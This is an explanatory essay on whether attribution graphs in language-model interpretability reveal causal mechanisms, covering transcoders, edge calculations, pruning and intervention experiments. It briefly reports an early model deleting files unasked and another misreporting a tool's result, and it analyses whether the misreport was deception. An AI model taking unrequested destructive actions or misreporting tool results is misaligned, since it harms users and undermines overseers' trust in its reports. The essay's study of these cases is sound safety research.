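# Do attribution graphs show how a language model computes, or only what goes together inside it?

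## What attribution graphs claim, and what would make the claim causal

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for pieces of information active inside the model, and its arrows stand for the effect of one piece on another. The graphs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the calculations inside neural networks in human terms. Researchers compute the graphs in a substitute for the language model, in which a more readable network replaces some of the original's parts, and then read the result as an account of the original. This inference can fail, because the arrows might pick out causes in the original or only patterns that accompany those causes.

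In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduce the method with a small example. They gave a language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the made-up acronym with "DAG". The graph for this completion has three main paths. One runs from the word "Digital" to a node that promotes a D in the right position. Similar paths run from "Analytics" to an A and from "Group" to a G, and all three feed a node that promotes "DAG" as a whole. How far we can read this graph as a description of what the model did depends on what the nodes are and where the arrows come from.

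### The parts of a language model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer in turn reads from the stream and adds its results back. The model then uses the final state of the stream to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention carries information from one position to another, so the word "Digital" can influence what the model writes several tokens later. The MLP works on one position at a time, through units called neurons that respond to patterns in the stream and add their output back to it.

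Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so has to "smear" each concept across many of them, as Ameisen and colleagues put it. To find a better unit than the neuron, researchers train a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few items from a very large stock. Each item, called a feature, is a direction in the model's internal activity that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. The dictionaries in *Circuit Tracing* held between 300,000 and 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred are active at any one token. A circuit is a set of model parts and the connections among them that, according to the researchers who describe it, carries out some behaviour.

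The dictionary behind an attribution graph is usually a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Swapping the MLP layers for transcoders gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues then fit this model to a single prompt. They fix the attention patterns and the model's internal rescaling of its activity at the values they had in the original model, and add back the transcoders' errors. The resulting local replacement model matches the original's outputs on that prompt exactly. The attribution graph is a map of this local replacement model.

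### Association and intervention

A car's low-fuel light comes on before the engine stops. Records would show that the light and an empty tank both precede the breakdown almost every time, so they can't show which one causes it. We can find out by changing each one separately, because filling the tank keeps the car running and unscrewing the bulb does not.

The same thing can happen inside a model. Suppose a model correctly completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and a researcher finds a feature that is active whenever, and only when, the answer is "Austin". Suppose also that no later part of the model uses this feature. The researcher could perfectly predict from the feature whether the answer is "Austin", but erasing the feature would not change the answer.

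OpenAI describes searching for the features behind an unwanted behaviour by comparing a model that shows the behaviour with a closely related model that does not. The features whose activity differs most between the two models need not cause the behaviour, and a shortlist based on that difference may miss the features that matter most.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal value, made to see what else changes. Ablation is an intervention that removes a value, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the output changes, the value mattered on that prompt. If it doesn't, either nothing used the value or another part of the model compensated for its removal.

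Patching replaces a value inside the model with the value from the same part of the model when it runs on a different prompt. A researcher might run the model on the question about Dallas and again on one about Oakland, copy a value from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, and see whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. The copied value is at least one that the model produces in normal use, while a zero may not be.

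Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream and lets the rest of the computation run. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the testing report published with the model), Anthropic used steering to check findings that were at first only correlations. Early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Features that mark an action as unsafe or against the rules were often active during these actions. Steering showed that such features encouraged the behaviour in some contexts and suppressed it in others, which their activity alone would not have revealed. Vectors for calm moods ("peaceful", "relaxed") made destructive actions more frequent, and vectors for frustration and paranoia made them rarer. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected. I take it as a warning against using a feature's label to guess even whether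 the feature makes a behaviour more or less likely.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

*CodeCircuit* (2026), a paper on using attribution graphs to infer whether code written by a language model is correct, introduces the graphs as a "causal, linear decomposition of a transformer model's computation". Its next sentence bases them on the local replacement model. Between those two sentences lie three different claims:

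1. An arrow in the graph is a cause inside the replacement model (the replacement claim).
2. The graph predicts what interventions on the original model will do (the prediction claim).
3. The original model passes through the same intermediate steps as the graph (the mechanism claim).

The claim about the replacement model is true by construction. Once attention and rescaling are fixed, features in the local replacement model affect one another linearly, and the input to each feature is exactly the sum of the weights on its incoming arrows. Each weight is the source's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, so changing the source changes the target's input by a known amount. In this respect the graph is better than a table of correlations, because a feature that affects nothing else in the replacement model gets no outgoing arrow, however well its activity predicts the answer.

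Association comes in earlier, when the transcoder is trained. It learns to predict an MLP layer's output, and it can do so using anything in the layer's input that reliably accompanies what the layer uses. Suppose the stream contains the unread "Austin" direction just before an MLP layer that promotes "Austin" because it detects "Texas" and "capital". A transcoder could learn to read the "Austin" direction instead, since on ordinary text that direction predicts the layer's output just as well. The graph would then contain a strong and correctly computed arrow from that direction to the answer. Erasing the direction would weaken the answer in the replacement model but have no effect in the original, where the arrow would reflect only an association. This example is hypothetical, and how often real transcoders behave this way is an empirical question.

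The prediction claim is about the original model, so only experiments on that model can support it. A researcher can push activity in the model's residual stream along the "Digital" feature's direction or against it, even though the model has no component labelled "Digital". If the acronym graph is right, suppressing the "Digital" features should weaken the support for D, and so for the whole answer "DAG", but leave the support for A and G largely intact. Ameisen and colleagues ran experiments of this type and report general qualitative agreement with their graphs, with some deviations. A graph might also be partly right, for example by predicting the direction of an effect but not its size, or by working for large groups of features but not for single ones.

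The mechanism claim is stronger. For the acronym, it is true only if the original model also works out the letters along separate paths and then combines them. A model that got from the three words to "DAG" in some other way could give the same output. Ameisen and colleagues state that even when the outputs match perfectly on the prompt, the mechanisms may not. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the two models respond to perturbations, so in practice they test the mechanism claim by testing the prediction claim.

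That is a sensible approach, because there is usually no known answer against which to check a language model's internal steps. But it can err in both directions. Two different mechanisms can respond alike to the few interventions that researchers try. A prediction can also fail even though the steps in the graph are right, because the local replacement model only approximates the original model around one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which follows a curve closely near one point and becomes less accurate further away. A large enough change to a feature may move the original model out of the region where the approximation is accurate.

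The dispute over attribution graphs concerns the prediction claim and the mechanism claim, and ordinary wording makes it hard to tell which one a writer means. *Circuit Tracing* says that the graphs "describe the steps a model used to produce an output", and later that "our replacement model may use different mechanisms from the underlying model". Both sentences are fair if the first describes the aim and the second the risk, but a reader who sees only the first will take it as the mechanism claim.

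### Two families of circuit methods

Researchers were looking for circuits before attribution graphs existed. Much of the evidence about circuits comes from other methods, which intervene on the original model's components, typically its attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) and MLP layers.

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, starts from a full diagram of these components and the connections among them. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the value passing along one connection at a time with the value from a contrasting prompt, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. The connections that remain are the circuit. Testing each connection separately is slow, so edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every replacement from gradients, the local slopes of the output with respect to each internal value. Its diagram has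 the original model's components as nodes and involves no replacement model, so despite its name, the method does not produce attribution graphs in the sense used here.

Component circuits and attribution graphs have nearly opposite strengths. ACDC keeps a connection in a circuit only after testing it with an intervention on the original model, so the method provides some causal evidence about that model. Edge attribution patching only estimates what such an intervention would do. But the nodes in these circuits are hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues object that large components play many unrelated roles, so knowing that an attention head matters doesn't tell us what it contributes. People can often name the nodes in an attribution graph, which describes a single prompt, while component circuits usually describe a task across many prompts. But when a researcher draws an attribution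 graph, nobody has yet tested it by intervening on the original model.

Findings about circuits of components, such as attention heads, don't automatically apply to attribution graphs. For example, most of the evidence on whether a behaviour has a single circuit concerns circuits of components. It may well apply to attribution graphs too, but that needs an argument, because errors in the transcoders can make a graph of features wrong in ways that don't affect a circuit of attention heads.

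### Where the graphs come from, and what rests on them

The core of the method dates from 2024, when Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits through transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, say their method uses essentially the same logic but extends it to transcoders whose features can write to several layers. Anthropic published their paper in March 2025 with a companion paper that applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use.

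The method spread once outsiders could run it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) introduced a library for drawing the graphs on freely available models, including Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and a website for exploring them. According to the announcement, the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. The tools also let users change feature values and watch the output, which is the kind of experiment needed to test the prediction claim. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the approach to Gemma-3-4b-it, which handles images as well as text.

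Developers have also used the graphs to judge a model before releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which the model misreported a tool's result. Testers gave the model a maths problem whose correct answer was 491 and a tool that wrongly returned 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception appeared in a first analysis, which raised the question of whether the model was misleading the user on purpose.

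The investigators then used crosscoders, a relative of the transcoder, to compute an attribution graph. It showed two competing mechanisms. One used an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's result. The other, which determined the answer, used an "ends in 91" feature from earlier in the prompt, where the model had already calculated the answer while reading the question. Anthropic concluded that the false report came from the model's attention to its own earlier calculation rather than from an intention to deceive. The deception features were active after the model had written 491, and an activation oracle (a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words) also associated the inserted answer with deception. Anthropic interprets this as the model recognising the discrepancy afterwards.

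The graph is the main evidence that the model's answer in this episode was a mistake rather than a lie. That conclusion needs the mechanism claim, or something close to it: the original model, and not only its substitute, must have taken 491 from the earlier calculation. Anthropic's account describes no ablation or steering of the "ends in 91" feature. Its other evidence mostly concerns what the model registered after writing the number, so it does little to settle why the model wrote it. The benign explanation is plausible and may still be right, but the case for it would be stronger if suppressing the earlier answer had made the model report 492.

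Anthropic's later assessments in 2026 rely more on tools that read out what a model represents. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mainly uses probes, which are simple detectors for chosen concepts, and a natural language autoencoder, which turns internal activity into short descriptions. The September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also uses a natural language autoencoder in its white-box analysis. The fuel-light problem applies to these tools in its plainest form. The June card cautions that a description alone indicates that the model associates its situation with a concept, but does not establish that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

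The change of tools reflects a change of priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved over the past year from a long-term effort to decompose models fully towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is a growing need to find the root causes of misbehaviour, including what in the context drove a model's decisions. A readout of associated concepts cannot identify these causes without an intervention or a trustworthy account of the mechanism.

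## How an attribution graph is computed

Researchers build an attribution graph in five steps. They train a transcoder, replace the language model's MLP layers with it, adjust the resulting model to a single prompt, calculate the graph's arrows, and remove most of them. Some of the numbers in the finished graph come directly from the original model's weights. Others come from a statistical fit to the model's recorded activity, and mainly because of these, an association can look like a cause in the graph.

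### Training the transcoder

To collect the training data, researchers run the original model on a large amount of text and save the MLP's input and output for each token at each layer. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens for their largest transcoder on a small 18-layer research model, and about 16 billion for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector (a vector is a list of numbers). The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature responds to the contents of the residual stream, and the decoder vector is what an active feature adds to the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses a separate transcoder for each layer, called a per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to that layer. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature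 has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one.

Let x(ℓ) stand for the residual stream at layer ℓ, and E(ℓ) for the matrix of all the encoder vectors at that layer. The activations of the features are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

JumpReLU keeps any number above a learned threshold and turns the rest into zeros, so most features are off at any given token. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write there:

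ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here D(k→ℓ) is the matrix of decoder vectors through which features at layer k write to layer ℓ. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to make the sum of two quantities as small as possible. One is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the estimate and the recorded output y(ℓ):

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers

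The other is a penalty on using many features at once:

sparsity penalty = λ Σ tanh( c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ ), summed over layers and features

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end, so their product measures how much the feature writes in total. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so strengthening an already strongly active feature adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore roughly counts the features in use. The researchers choose λ and c. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction, and there is no correct setting. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* instead controls sparsity by keeping only the 48 most active features in each transcoder, and trains on the reconstruction error alone.

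In effect, the transcoder is a very large regression that predicts MLP outputs from the residual stream. The loss compares its outputs with those of the MLPs, and no term covers the neurons inside the MLPs or how they produce those outputs. A cross-layer feature can use the residual stream at layer 3 to predict the output of the MLP at layer 10, although the real MLP receives only the residual stream at layer 10. The sparsity penalty can favour such shortcuts, because one feature that writes to many layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of several features.

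Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for one on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and over 3,800 hours for a larger one on the 9-billion version. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports training one on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Per-layer transcoders take less compute to train for the same number of features, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses them to compute graphs for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

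### The replacement model

The replacement model runs like the original, except that at each layer the transcoder computes its features from the MLP's input, and the sum of the features' contributions replaces the MLP's output. The token embeddings (the vectors that initially represent each token), the attention layers and the final step that turns the residual stream into logits keep their original weights.

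The transcoder learned from activations recorded in the original model, but in the replacement model its input includes its own output from earlier layers. By layer 10, the residual stream contains errors from nine layers, so the features respond to inputs unlike those in their training data, and the errors build up.

To see how much this hurts, Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model unaided and checked whether its most likely next token matched the original's. With their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model (10 million features), the two agreed about 50% of the time. They tested only tokens from ordinary text that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude "boring" ones. Agreement would presumably be higher on very predictable tokens, so 50% is not an estimate for text in general.

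### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

The local replacement model freezes attention and normalisation at their values in the original model and adds the transcoder's errors back in, so that its output matches the original's. If it produced "Houston" where the original produced "Austin", it would be of little use for explaining how the original reached its answer.

Researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. An attention pattern sets how much each position takes from each earlier one. The model divides the residual stream by a normalisation denominator before passing it to a layer, to control its scale. Researchers also add back the error, which is the true MLP output minus the transcoder's estimate, as a constant at every layer and token position.

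With the errors added back, the outputs would match exactly however bad the transcoder was. Suppose one number in the true MLP output is 10 and the transcoder's estimate is 7. The error term is 3, and 7 + 3 = 10. If the estimate had been −50, the error term would have been 60, and the total would still have been 10. Even a transcoder with random weights would give an exact match, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. It is more informative to measure how much of the output has to come from the error terms.

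The error terms also make the local replacement model specific to its prompt. They are fixed numbers, so they stay the same when something else in the network changes, but the parts of the original model's computation that the transcoder failed to capture may well change. Hanna and Ameisen therefore describe the local replacement model as behaving identically to the original "only on the given input".

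### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node. Output nodes stand for tokens the model might produce next. Ameisen and colleagues include enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten, and usually need fewer than three. Feature nodes stand for the features active at each position in the prompt. Input nodes stand for the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Error nodes stand for the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Error nodes can have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the method can't trace where their content came from.

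The arrows, or edges, run from tokens, features and error nodes to features and outputs. The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is a virtual weight, the change in the target's input for each unit of source activity. The word "virtual" indicates that no single connection in the original model holds this number. It comes from multiplying several others together:

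w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ) · J(ℓ→t) e(t)

Here d(s,ℓ) is the decoder vector the source uses to write to layer ℓ, and e(t) is the target's encoder vector. The sum covers every layer from the source's own to the last one before the target. The matrix J(ℓ→t) describes how a vector written at layer ℓ, at the source's position, reaches the target's layer and position. For an output node, e(t) is instead the vector the original model uses to compute the logit of that node's token.

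As an example with invented numbers, suppose a source feature writes the vector (2, 0, 1), and a target at the same token position has the encoder vector (1, 3, 1). The residual stream carries the source's vector forward unchanged, so the virtual weight is 2×1 + 0×3 + 1×1 = 3. If the source's activation is 2, the edge is 6. If the target is instead at a later position, the information has to travel through an attention head, because the residual stream does not connect different positions. A head that gives the source's position a weight of 0.5 and copies the vector unchanged would halve the virtual weight to 1.5 and the edge to 3. Real heads alter the vector by multiplying it by a matrix of the model's weights. J adds up all such routes, including those through several heads in succession.

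Without freezing, this calculation would fail. A stronger source could change which positions a head attends to, or increase the normalisation denominator and so shrink everything else in the stream. Doubling the source would then not simply double its effect, and two sources together could have an effect different from the sum of their separate ones. Once the patterns and denominators are constants, all that remains between one feature and the next is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The edges into a target therefore add up exactly to its pre-activation, the number that the feature computes before it applies its threshold:

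pre-activation of t = sum of all edges into t

The price is that the graph omits any influence a feature has by changing where the model attends.

The contributions add up only before the threshold is applied. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2.5 and receives 3 from one source and 2 from another. Its pre-activation is 5, and the first source supplies 60% of it. Without that source, the pre-activation falls to 2 and the feature switches off completely. For this reason, *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the same procedure to image-generating diffusion models, decomposes the pre-activation rather than the activation. This also works when the target feature is inactive.

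An edge combines fitted numbers with numbers measured in the original model. The encoder and decoder vectors are fitted, and the source feature's activation comes from applying a fitted encoder to the original model's residual stream. The path between the features runs through the original model's attention and residual connections, with attention patterns measured on the prompt. If the transcoder has picked out the right features, the connections among them are largely the model's own, but the calculation is equally exact if it has picked out the wrong ones.

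Papers on attribution graphs often use the word "exact", which is easy to misread. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *circuit-tracer*, the open-source library for drawing these graphs, fairly contrast the method's exact edges with the rougher gradient estimates in earlier feature circuits. But the edges are exact for the local replacement model, conditional on the frozen quantities. Hanna and Ameisen say that features in the graph are guaranteed to be causally relevant "under the assumptions" of the method, and one of those assumptions is that the transcoder's features can stand in for the MLPs.

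A single backward pass, the operation that normally calculates gradients during training, finds all the edges into one target. The pass carries the target's encoder vector back through the frozen network, and the result is multiplied by each earlier node's output. The total amount of computation grows with the number of active features, so Hanna and Ameisen computed incoming edges for at most the 7,500 most influential features. A graph then took from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

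In the attribution graph for the acronym "DAG", one feature promotes the letters "DA". Its two largest inputs are 0.098 from a "digital" feature and 0.083 from an "analyses" feature, which is consistent with the model assembling the acronym from the words' initials. The third largest, 0.071, comes from an error node at layer 12, so the graph leaves a sizeable part of an important feature's input unexplained even in the method's showcase example.

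### Influence along paths

Edges give only direct effects, and most of what a token contributes to an answer passes through several features. Ameisen and colleagues measure the influence of one node on another along all paths at once. They take the absolute value of every edge and then divide the edges into each node by their total, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. Call the resulting table of shares A. Multiplying A by itself gives the shares that travel along two-step paths, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and so on. The sum over all lengths is the influence matrix:

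B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The series ends because arrows only run forwards through the network, and the expression on the right gives the whole sum with a single matrix inversion.

In an imaginary graph for the question about Dallas, the output "Austin" receives an input of 4 from a "say Austin" feature and 1 from an error node, so "say Austin" supplies 4/5 = 0.8 of the output's input. The "say Austin" feature receives 3 from a "Texas" feature and 1 from a second error node, so "Texas" supplies 3/4 = 0.75 of its input. The "Texas" feature receives all its input from the token "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" on the output is therefore 1 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The first error node contributes 0.2 directly, and the second contributes 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 through "say Austin", so errors account for 0.4 of the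 influence on the output.

In this small graph, removing "Dallas" would reduce the support for "Austin" by 60%, matching the 0.6, if the "say Austin" feature stays on. That feature would then receive 1 instead of 4 and pass on 1 instead of 4, so the output's total would fall from 5 to 2. But if the feature's threshold is above 1, it switches off and the total falls to 1, a drop of 80%. Both figures describe the local replacement model. The original model may respond differently, because there the errors need not stay constant.

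Taking absolute values also discards the sign of every effect, so a ranking by influence does not distinguish features that support an answer from features that oppose it. Two features that push the answer up by 3 and down by 3 together have no net effect, yet both receive large influence scores. The edges themselves keep their signs. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features have positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative ones to "football". Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero before calculating the shares, but that removes suppression from the scores.

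### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To make the graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. Of the edges that remain, they keep those that account for 98%. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. They describe both thresholds as arbitrary and chosen by hand.

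The pruning threshold strongly affects how many nodes remain. For another made-up acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the default threshold leaves 55 nodes, a looser threshold of 95% leaves 236, and a stricter one of 70% leaves 27. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. It falls from 0.87 at the 95% threshold to 0.58 at 70%, because the calculation treats everything that pruning removes as error.

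In their part of a replication report by researchers from five organisations, Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of getting a sparse graph. One is to train a very sparse transcoder, and the other is to train a less sparse one and prune the graph harder afterwards. Combining the two worked best, and they recommend a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should have.

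People do the last part of the reduction by hand. They label the features, mostly by looking at texts in which each feature is active, and group those that seem to have the same role into a supernode, treated as one unit. The acronym prompt activates three features for "digital", which respond to different capitalisation and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, so the researchers merged them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Their simplified diagrams also leave out necessary but "boring" nodes, such as features indicating that the prompt is a maths problem, and they deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain. Readers mostly see these diagrams, but the statistics on fit usually describe a larger graph.

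### How good the fit is

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average of 88 features active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, which is roughly the share of the MLP outputs that it failed to reproduce. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on average, and an error of 21.7%. These errors are averages over layers and over text resembling the training data, and the error on an unusual prompt can be much higher.

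Unlike reconstruction error, which applies to the transcoder in general, the replacement score applies to a single graph. It is the fraction of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. In the Dallas example it would be 0.6. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the advantage of cross-layer transcoders with a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The replacement score for this prompt is 0.61 with a cross-layer graph and 0.37 with a per-layer one. Average replacement scores over a larger set of prompts also favour the cross-layer design. The completeness scores for the two "telephone" graphs are nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Replacement scores multiply along a path, so if each step has a moderate share of error, little of a long chain's influence can be traced to the prompt.

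More recently, Draye and colleagues reported somewhat higher figures for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. Their transcoders explain 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. These models are small, and the prompts differ from those in *Circuit Tracing*, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the method has improved.

A replacement model that imitates the original more closely does not always give a more complete graph. Shabalin and colleagues further trained a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. A standard measure of the difference between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the reconstruction error hardly changed, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried training on the replacement score itself and found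 the results unstable and noisy, so reconstruction error remains the usual training target.

None of these scores measures whether the original model uses the same features. A replacement score of 0.8 means that 80% of the influence in the substitute can be traced back to the prompt through features. If one of those features reads a direction that the original ignores, like the unread "Austin" direction discussed earlier, the path through it still counts as fully explained. A useful graph needs high scores, since a graph dominated by errors explains little, but high scores can't show whether its arrows represent causes in the original.

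### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but the fitted vectors are the same for every prompt. This was the main attraction of transcoders for Dunefsky and colleagues. Between two features at the same token position, the part of the virtual weight that travels along the residual stream depends only on the source's decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector. With cross-layer features it is

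V(s,t) = ( sum of the source's decoder vectors up to the target's layer ) · e(t)

A researcher could in principle use such weights to learn what activates a feature in general, without looking at any text. Dunefsky and colleagues did something similar with an early feature in GPT-2 small, multiplying its encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to certain European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

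The results are harder to use for most pairs of features. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be at right angles, and nearly every pair has some overlap. Two features that are never active together may therefore have a large virtual weight between them, even though that weight has no effect on what the model does with real text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many had no clear relation to games.

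They then sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the strongest 0.0001% of positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that never occurred together in this sample. They note that a larger sample might have revealed rare cases where these weights have an effect. Graphs for single prompts largely avoid this problem because they contain only features active on the prompt.

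One remedy is to look at a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed features for numbers that end in 5.

A more general remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features occur together:

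corrected weight = V(s,t) × average of a(s)a(t) / average of a(t)

The averages are taken over a large sample of text. If two features never occur together, the product a(s)a(t) is always zero, so the connection disappears. Many more of the game-name feature's top connections then became interpretable.

But co-occurrence is a correlation, so the correction reintroduces correlation into a measure that was appealing because it came from weights. Suppose a connection has a virtual weight of 0.02, but its two features often appear in the same documents and the co-occurrence factor is 30. The corrected weight is 0.6, which puts it above a connection with a virtual weight of 0.5 and a factor of 1. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights became strong after the correction. The correction can also make the opposite error when one feature suppresses another. If the first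 reliably keeps the second switched off, the two are never active together, so the correction sets their connection to zero, even though the first is the reason the second is inactive.

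## What interventions on the original model confirm

Edges, influence scores and virtual weights all come from calculations on a substitute for the language model. The main evidence that they also describe the original model comes from interventions on it. Claude 3.5 Haiku was about to name the capital of Texas, but when researchers swapped one group of features for another, it named the capital of California. Inserting a feature from one poem into other poems often changed the last word of their next line. Such results need explaining if attribution graphs show only what goes together inside the model.

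### How to change a feature in the original model

To change a transcoder feature in the original model, researchers run the model on a prompt and apply the feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, which gives the feature's activation. They then choose a new activation and adjust the output of the original's MLP:

new MLP output = old MLP output + (new activation − old activation) × decoder vector

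If the activation is 5 and the researchers set it to 0, they subtract five times the decoder vector from the MLP's output. The rest of the output stays the same, including the part that the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

This is enough for a per-layer transcoder. But changing a cross-layer feature's output at every layer during an ordinary run risks counting its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the output of the layer 3 MLP may depend on the output of layer 2. If so, subtracting the feature's contribution at layer 2 already reduces what the layer 3 MLP writes, and subtracting its contribution at layer 3 removes the same effect again.

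Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and save its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a range of layers, such as 1 to 5, and add the change in the feature's contribution to the saved MLP output at each of these layers.
3. They run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these altered values, so the MLPs there cannot react to the change.
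4. After the last layer of the range, the intervention layer, the original MLPs run freely on the altered residual stream. The researchers compare the later features and the output with those of the first run.

The attention patterns keep their saved values throughout, as they do in the graph, so the experiment tests how the original model's later MLPs respond.

Iterative patching also lets the change affect later features inside the range. The researchers change a feature at layer 1, recompute the features at layer 2 from the result, and continue this way to the end of the range. They then insert the resulting residual stream into the original model. This captures more of a feature's total effect, but the transcoder, rather than the original model, computes the effects inside the range, and its errors accumulate from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching better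 suited to checking a graph, because it changes fewer things at once.

### From Austin to Sacramento

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found signs of both in their attribution graph. On the two-step path, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The two branches meet in features that promote the answer "Austin".

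The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the "Texas" and "say Austin" features less active but hardly changed the "say a capital" features. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The model's answers also changed in sensible ways. Without the "Dallas" group it named other state capitals, and without the "say a capital" group it continued with something other than a capital.

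The main experiment used features from a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. Suppressing the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activating the "California" features from the Oakland prompt made the model answer "Sacramento".

Damaging a neural network can easily make its answers worse, but is much less likely to produce the right answer to a different question. If the "Texas" features merely accompanied the answer, replacing them with "California" features should have left "Austin" in place. The result is good evidence that later parts of the model use these features to select a capital. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the memorised link.

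Similar swaps worked for other places, though the injection had to be stronger when the new place was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for such places may fit less naturally into the mechanism. All the swaps started from one prompt, so they don't give a success rate.

In the same study, the researchers also tested whether features keep their role in different languages. They gave Haiku prompts in English, French and Chinese asking for the opposite of "small". When they replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" found with an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. Features that merely accompanied English answers would be unlikely to have these effects in Chinese.

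### Planning a rhyme

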